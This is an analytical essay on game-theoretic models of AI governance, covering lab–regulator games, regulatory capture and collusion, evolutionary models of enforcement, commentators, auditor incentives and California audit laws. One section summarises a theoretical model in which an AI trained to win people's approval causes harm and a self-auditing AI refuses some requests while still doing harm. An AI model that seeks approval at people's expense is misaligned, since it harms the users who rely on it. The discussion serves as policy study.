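Public calls for slower development, such as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 and Amodei's essay that September, raise the same difficulty. A lab in either game can sincerely want everyone to slow down, because both games have a safe outcome that all players prefer to the unsafe one. Support for a slower pace is therefore weak evidence about which game the labs are in.

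If the labs face a coordination problem, a public letter could help by making each lab more confident that the others will slow down. Because there are several labs, each would have to be very confident about every rival. If a lab has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is 59%. If a single fast rival is enough to win the race, that is below the 68% a player needs when the maximum risk is 60%.

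If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, greater confidence doesn't help, and they would need an agreement with penalties or a law. Amodei's essay fits either reading. Anthropic went ahead with outside evaluators without waiting for other labs. A lab can let evaluators in without falling far behind, but it may lose its position if it slows down alone.

The labs' attitude to verification would be better evidence of which game they are in. A lab in a coordination problem mainly wants proof that its rivals are being careful and has little to hide about its own conduct, whereas a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would like strict checks on its rivals and weak ones on itself. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought editorial control over their evaluators' findings, but this is weak evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab in either game has trade secrets to protect. Anthropic also later gave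 up any veto over METR's reports.

A regulator that can't tell whether labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or only need reassurance should probably plan for the prisoner's dilemma and set a minimum standard with penalties. If the labs only needed reassurance, it will have spent more on enforcement than necessary, but reassurance alone would not stop labs in a prisoner's dilemma from racing. This reasoning holds if the risk is high enough to justify the safety measures and the standard covers every serious competitor. A national regulator may be unable to cover them all. If it binds only the labs in its own country, it could leave them in the position of the player who gets 5.4, and they would then have good reason to lobby against the rule even if they would have welcomed one that covered everybody.

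## Regulators, auditors and users with interests of their own

Lobbying against a rule can work only if the people who write or enforce it care about something besides safety, and most do. Agencies need funding every year, and their officials answer to ministers who may want the labs' investment more than inspections. Officials also expect blame if a model causes a disaster, or if a company moves abroad to avoid regulation. Some hope to work for a lab later, at several times their present salary.

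These motives can change the game. Suppose playing Flexible gives officials an extra 3, whatever the lab does, because it keeps their job prospects open. Flexible then becomes their dominant policy. In Game 1 the lab responds with Open, so the officials' bias removes the guarded equilibrium and produces the outcome both sides like best. In Game 2 the lab responds with Minimal, which leaves the public with a lenient regulator and a secretive lab. The lab gets 5 and the officials get 3, all of it from their job prospects.

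Fear of blame has the opposite effect. If being lenient lowers officials' payoff by 3, they get at most 1 from choosing Flexible, so they always choose Strict. Even a careful lab then does best by disclosing little.

### Capture and collusion

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. Capture can happen without bribes, because officials who rely on an industry for information, expertise or political support may gradually adopt its point of view. AISI, for example, depends on access that labs give voluntarily, so it has a reason to avoid offending them, though it may not act on that reason.

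Collusion is narrower. An inspector and the firm under inspection agree, openly or tacitly, to hide something from the authority that the inspector works for. Jean Tirole modelled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). The inspector in his model sometimes finds evidence, which it can conceal but cannot forge. To deter collusion, the authority must pay the inspector a reward R for evidence such that

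R ≥ kG,

where G is what the firm gains if the evidence stays hidden, and k is the share of that gain that a secret deal can deliver to the inspector. In Tirole's original model, money changes hands freely and k is 1. In later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont, he allowed for the cost of making secret deals, which lowers k.

In Game 4, the lab gains 2 from a hidden violation and loses 8 from a discovered one, so G is 10. The reward that keeps the inspector honest must therefore be at least 10, and it must increase with the penalty. If the penalty rises to 18, the reward must rise to 20.

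A frontier lab could easily have tens of millions of euros at stake, and no public agency will pay an inspector that much for a finding. Lowering k is more practical. If the lab can offer only a future job, and the inspector values that job at 40% of the lab's loss from being caught, a reward of 4 is enough in Game 4. A rule that makes officials wait a year or two before joining a lab lowers k further. The authority can also have several people check the same evidence, so the lab would have to win over all of them.

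### Strategies that spread by imitation

Tirole's players work out each other's incentives and respond to them. Evolutionary game theory assumes less reasoning. It describes large populations whose members copy whoever seems to be doing better, as the companies do in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments. Scholz's case for tit-for-tat also drew on the idea that successful strategies spread.

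The standard description is the replicator equation. If a share x of a population uses one strategy and everyone else uses another, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the average payoffs of the two strategies. The better strategy spreads, and it spreads fastest when its advantage is large and both strategies are common enough for people to compare them. With more than two strategies, the share x_i of each one changes at the rate x_i(f_i − f̄), where f̄ is the population's average payoff.

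For Game 1, let x be the share of labs that are Open and y the share of regulators that are Flexible. Then

- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 2), and
- dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 2).

If more than half of the labs start out Open and more than two-thirds of the regulators start out Flexible, both shares grow until everyone cooperates. If both shares start below those levels, everyone ends up guarded. The thresholds are the same as when a single lab and a single regulator reasoned about each other, but the outcome now depends on the starting shares instead of on what each side believes about the other.

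A state of this process is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. If every lab were Open and every regulator Strict, nothing would change, because nobody would have a more successful neighbour to copy. But this state is not stable, because if a few labs tried Minimal, the rest would follow. Every stable state is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria, such as the mixed one in Game 1, are not stable. In Game 4, the shares of auditing regulators and violating labs circle the mixed equilibrium for ever.

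### Why regulators stop enforcing

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to three populations: users, who decide whether to adopt an AI system; developers, who decide whether to make it safe; and regulators, who decide whether to enforce the rules or cut corners. The table gives the payoffs in the paper's main numerical examples.

| | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
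| User | 4 from adopting safe AI, 4ε from adopting unsafe AI | None |
| Developer | 4 if the user adopts | 0.5 for safety; 1.5 if a regulator punishes it for unsafe AI |
| Regulator | 4 if the user adopts | 0.5 for enforcing; another 0.5 for punishing a developer |

The number ε measures how much users benefit from unsafe AI, and is negative if they would be better off without it. The regulator's payoff of 4 represents funding that depends on adoption, such as fees or a tax on sales.

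A regulator that enforces the rules loses at least 0.5 and gets nothing in return, so lax regulators always do better and the others copy them. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety. Users adopt the unsafe product if ε is positive and refuse it if ε is negative. The size of the penalty makes no difference, since nobody imposes it. In Game 4, the regulator audited because it lost 10 if it missed a violation. Without that loss it would never audit, and the regulators in this model are in effect in that position.

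The government could pay regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. With a reward of 2, regulators keep 1.5 after the cost of punishing. If all users adopt AI, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. These are the incentives of the audit game, and some simulations produced the same kind of cycle. In other runs, with different starting shares and values of ε, users stopped adopting AI, and both safety and enforcement disappeared.

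Alalawi and colleagues also describe a more attractive outcome, in which all users adopt AI, every developer is safe, and no regulator enforces. They list it as stable when unsafe AI is harmful and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, but this appears to be a mistake. An unsafe developer in that population would save 0.5 and face no penalty, so others would copy it. The paper's own stability formula also implies that the outcome is unstable.

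### Trust that depends on the regulator's record

In the model's second remedy, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record, so a lax regulator loses its funding of 4. Even when there are no unsafe developers to catch, a regulator gets 3.5 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't. The state in which all users adopt AI, all developers are safe and all regulators enforce is then stable, provided that enforcement costs less than 4 and the penalty is greater than the 0.5 that safety costs.

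If enforcement costs 5, the remedy fails, because even the full 4 doesn't cover it. Conditional trust then leaves users worse off if ε is positive, because they refuse unsafe AI that would have benefited them a little. They refuse it because no regulator has earned their trust.

A second difficulty arises even when enforcement costs are low. If hardly anyone is willing to adopt AI, a regulator gains almost nothing from a good record. With safe developers and an enforcement cost of 0.5, a regulator benefits from enforcing only if more than one user in eight is ready to adopt. Below that share, regulators do not enforce, and users remain right to distrust them. Conditional trust therefore turns the regulator's problem into a coordination problem like Game 1.

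In the simulations, chance helped populations escape such traps. Each population had 100 members, and a member who compared payoffs with someone earning 4 more copied them only about 60% of the time. With this randomness, conditional trust led all three groups to cooperate when enforcement was cheap, however small the reward for catching violators.

All of this assumes that users can see regulators' records accurately and at no cost. The funding assumption also poorly fits an agency with a fixed budget, such as the EU's AI Office. It fits private auditors better, since a seal of approval that customers ignore is worth little to the company paying for it.

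### Who tells the users?

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added a fourth population of commentators, such as journalists and academics, who advise users. A commentator can investigate, which ensures that the advice is right, or guess, which leaves it wrong half the time. Right advice improves a commentator's reputation by b and wrong advice damages it by w. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

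(b + w)/2 > the cost of investigating.

With b at 5 and w at 1, commentators investigate if it costs 0.5 but not if it costs 5.

The effect of commentators depends on whom they investigate. When they investigate developers, users learn which products are safe, and an unsafe developer loses sales worth 4, which is a stronger threat than the penalty of 1.5. Developers become safe, and regulators stop enforcing because they have nothing left to do. When commentators investigate regulators, they supply the records that conditional trust requires, and regulators keep enforcing as long as enforcement is cheap enough.

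The first arrangement looks attractive, but it needs commentators who can find out what happens inside a lab. No journalist could have discovered the Medicare break-in by testing a public chatbot. For frontier models, the cost of investigating is probably closer to 5 than to 0.5, unless labs have to disclose more. Commentators in the theoretical model also gain by being right, while real ones may earn more by being alarming or by staying friendly with companies that give them interviews.

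Users can also check for themselves. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds, and trust means checking less often. Some users always adopt without checking, some never adopt, and others check every round and leave after an unsafe one. A more trusting group checks until it has seen three safe rounds, and then only a quarter of the time, which cuts its total checking by slightly more than half. A more suspicious group instead checks less after three unsafe rounds.

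Safety costs the developer 0.5 a round, and adoption is worth 4 to it. Suppose the penalty for unsafe AI is only 0.1. If a user never checks, the developer gets 3.9 a round from unsafe AI and 3.5 from safe AI. If a user checks from the start, the developer of unsafe AI makes one sale in ten rounds, an average of 0.39 a round. If all users are willing to adopt at first, unsafe AI earns the developer more than safe AI only when more than about 89% of them never check, so a small minority who check can protect the rest.

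The burden of checking falls on the minority of users who do it. In the simulations, developers settled on safety when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When each check reduced the payoff by 0.5, users gradually stopped checking before they adopted, developers exploited them, users resumed checking, and the cycle repeated. When the reduction was 1, adoption collapsed and developers stayed unsafe.

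A situation in which developers build safe AI and users never check it is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI is greater than the cost of safety. Bashir and colleagues conclude that cheap monitoring and meaningful penalties are both needed. But their model applies the penalty automatically, so it leaves out the problem of persuading a regulator to impose it, which is where the three-population model began.

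### An AI that audits itself

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community without outside auditors, where people choose between two AI systems. One is trained to win their approval. The other scores the harm each possible action would do and picks the action with the lowest score, which sometimes means refusing a request. People gradually learn from each other about harm the first system has done.

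Under certain assumptions about how readily people respond to such reports, the self-auditing system almost certainly takes over once adoption passes a critical level. The community must be small enough for this to happen before its shared resources run out.

A self-auditing system can take over and still do harm. Suppose the audit gives equal weight to deceit and aggression, and an action reduces deceit by 3 but increases aggression by 1. The audit counts this as an improvement of 2, but a community that minds aggression four times as much as deceit is worse off by 1. In the model, universal adoption can't be reversed, so the harm from a badly weighted audit persists. Lewis-Sandy concludes that self-auditing is not enough in general to prevent harm.

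This is a single-author theoretical paper, computer checks cover only part of its mathematics, and it does not include a regulator. But the same problem applies to human auditors, who can measure the wrong thing even when they are honest and diligent.

### Language models in the roles

Some of the same researchers have had language models play these games. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) assigned GPT-4o and Mistral Large the roles of user, developer and regulator, with one model playing all three roles in each game.

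In single-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. It made GPT-4o's players trust and comply more, even when enforcement was so expensive that the theory predicts failure. Mistral Large's players mostly cooperated without conditional trust, but with it users refused, developers were unsafe and regulators were lax, even when enforcement was cheap. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first and then less, while cooperation among Mistral's players dipped and recovered.

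Balabanova and colleagues ran single-round games with commentators. Both models investigated as commentators when the reputational reward was high enough, as predicted. When they played regulators, they mostly failed to enforce even with commentators watching, which did not fit the theory.

The result reverses when the experimenter changes the model, so it is weak evidence about governments. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the choice of model has a profound effect, and that the players may be repeating opinions about AI regulation from their training data. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones.

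The task is also very different from running an agency. In the prompt that Balabanova and colleagues published, the model reads a short description of the four roles and a list of 16 outcomes with their payoffs, and must answer with only "Option A" or "Option B". The prompt does not define the options. It describes leniency before verification, but the payoffs show that Option A is verification, the costly choice. A model that matched the options to the order of the description would select verification when its reasoning favored leniency, and vice versa. Balabanova and colleagues used neutral labels to prevent bias from loaded words, but the labels make it hard to tell a strategic choice from a misreading.

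These experiments would matter more if governments started letting language models make enforcement decisions. The experiments would then test the actual decision-maker, though they would still need realistic cases.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

Governments may leave enforcement to private firms. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, in which a government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must hire one of them. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how the government should pay these regulators, which count as auditors here.

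An auditor chooses between good work, which costs it 1 and detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, and cheap work, which detects nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how to behave. The government can pay the auditor a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, or a fee that it keeps unless it misses unsafe behaviour, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The table gives the auditor's payoff under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

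| Companies are | Bounty: good work | Bounty: cheap work | Vigilant: good work | Vigilant: cheap work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. When companies behave well in front of good auditors, those auditors have no violations to catch. Under a bounty, good auditors therefore lose money, auditors who cut corners replace them, and the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant fee rewards auditors for deterring violations, so good work is profitable as long as the fee is more than 1. The other rows show why some auditors in the simulations still cut corners, since nobody notices poor auditing if companies are safe regardless.

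In the three-population model, the reward for catches was a bounty, and it failed for the same reason. Conditional trust works more like the vigilant fee, because a regulator with a good record is funded whether or not it catches anyone.

Bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations, as Bova and colleagues point out. Tirole's reward for evidence avoids this only because the inspector in his model can't forge evidence, but the results of AI safety tests often leave room for interpretation.

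The vigilant fee depends on the government discovering what the auditor missed, which it always does in the model. If it found out only one time in four, a cheap auditor would keep three-quarters of its fee on average, and the fee would have to exceed 4 rather than 1. A government that pays private auditors therefore still needs its own experts.

Bova and colleagues found that a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate would deter more unsafe behaviour than the market, but would also hold back companies whose risks were worth taking. The comparison favours the government because its regulator is assumed never to cut corners. But the case for the market is weaker if much of the harm falls on outsiders, because holding companies back then matters less.

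### Who chooses and pays the auditor in California?

Two California laws from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, gave private auditing a legal basis, and two large labs backed them. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal similar to a regulatory market, in which the state would approve private organisations and developers could apply to them for certification. AB 1405 began as a bill to create a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct.

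Approval and registration determine who may audit, but an auditor's incentives depend more on who chooses it and who pays it. If the lab does both, as in Illinois, an auditor that reports a serious failing may lose the client. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably.

The threat of losing its licence can keep an auditor honest, but the threat is stronger for auditors with more clients. Suppose an auditor is certain to lose one client if it reports a failing, and will lose all its clients if it conceals the failing and the state finds out. If all clients are equally valuable, an auditor with ten does better by reporting honestly when the chance of discovery is above 10%, while an auditor with two needs that chance to be above 50%. An auditor that specialises in frontier labs is likely to have only a few clients, because there are only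 a handful of such labs.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the experimenters instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer has the same conflict of interest, although a model's safety is harder to judge than a factory's pollution is to measure.

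The labs' support for the California laws doesn't show which arrangement they want. Their views on assigned auditors, which Anthropic's proposed framework includes, would be better evidence.

### Can a handful of labs be a population?

Most of these models describe large populations. Bova and colleagues simulate 50 companies and 50 auditors, and Alalawi and colleagues simulate 100 members in each group. By contrast, only six companies signed the White House accord, and the EU has only one AI Office. The leaders of such organisations have lawyers and economists to help them plan ahead, and they have few peers to copy.

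Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less likely to learn by imitation, but argue that evolutionary models are still a useful first approximation. Even the largest labs are unsure what a new technology is worth, and regulators are unsure how hard it will be to evaluate, so both have reason to experiment and copy what works. A few companies can also be active in many different applications. They add that the method is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a single agent learns from its own successes and failures.

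The reply is reasonable for users and for the many firms that build on frontier models, but less convincing for the labs, which can't learn by trial and error what happens after a catastrophe.

Some of the results hold even if players don't learn by imitation. In the three-population model without rewards, enforcement is a dominated strategy, so even a perfectly rational regulator would choose not to enforce. Bova and colleagues also derive the failure of bounties by assuming that auditors anticipate how companies will respond. Cooperation under conditional trust is a Nash equilibrium as well as a stable state. But the cycles and the share of time that populations spend in each state do depend on how people learn, and they are a poor basis for predicting what five labs and one regulator will do.
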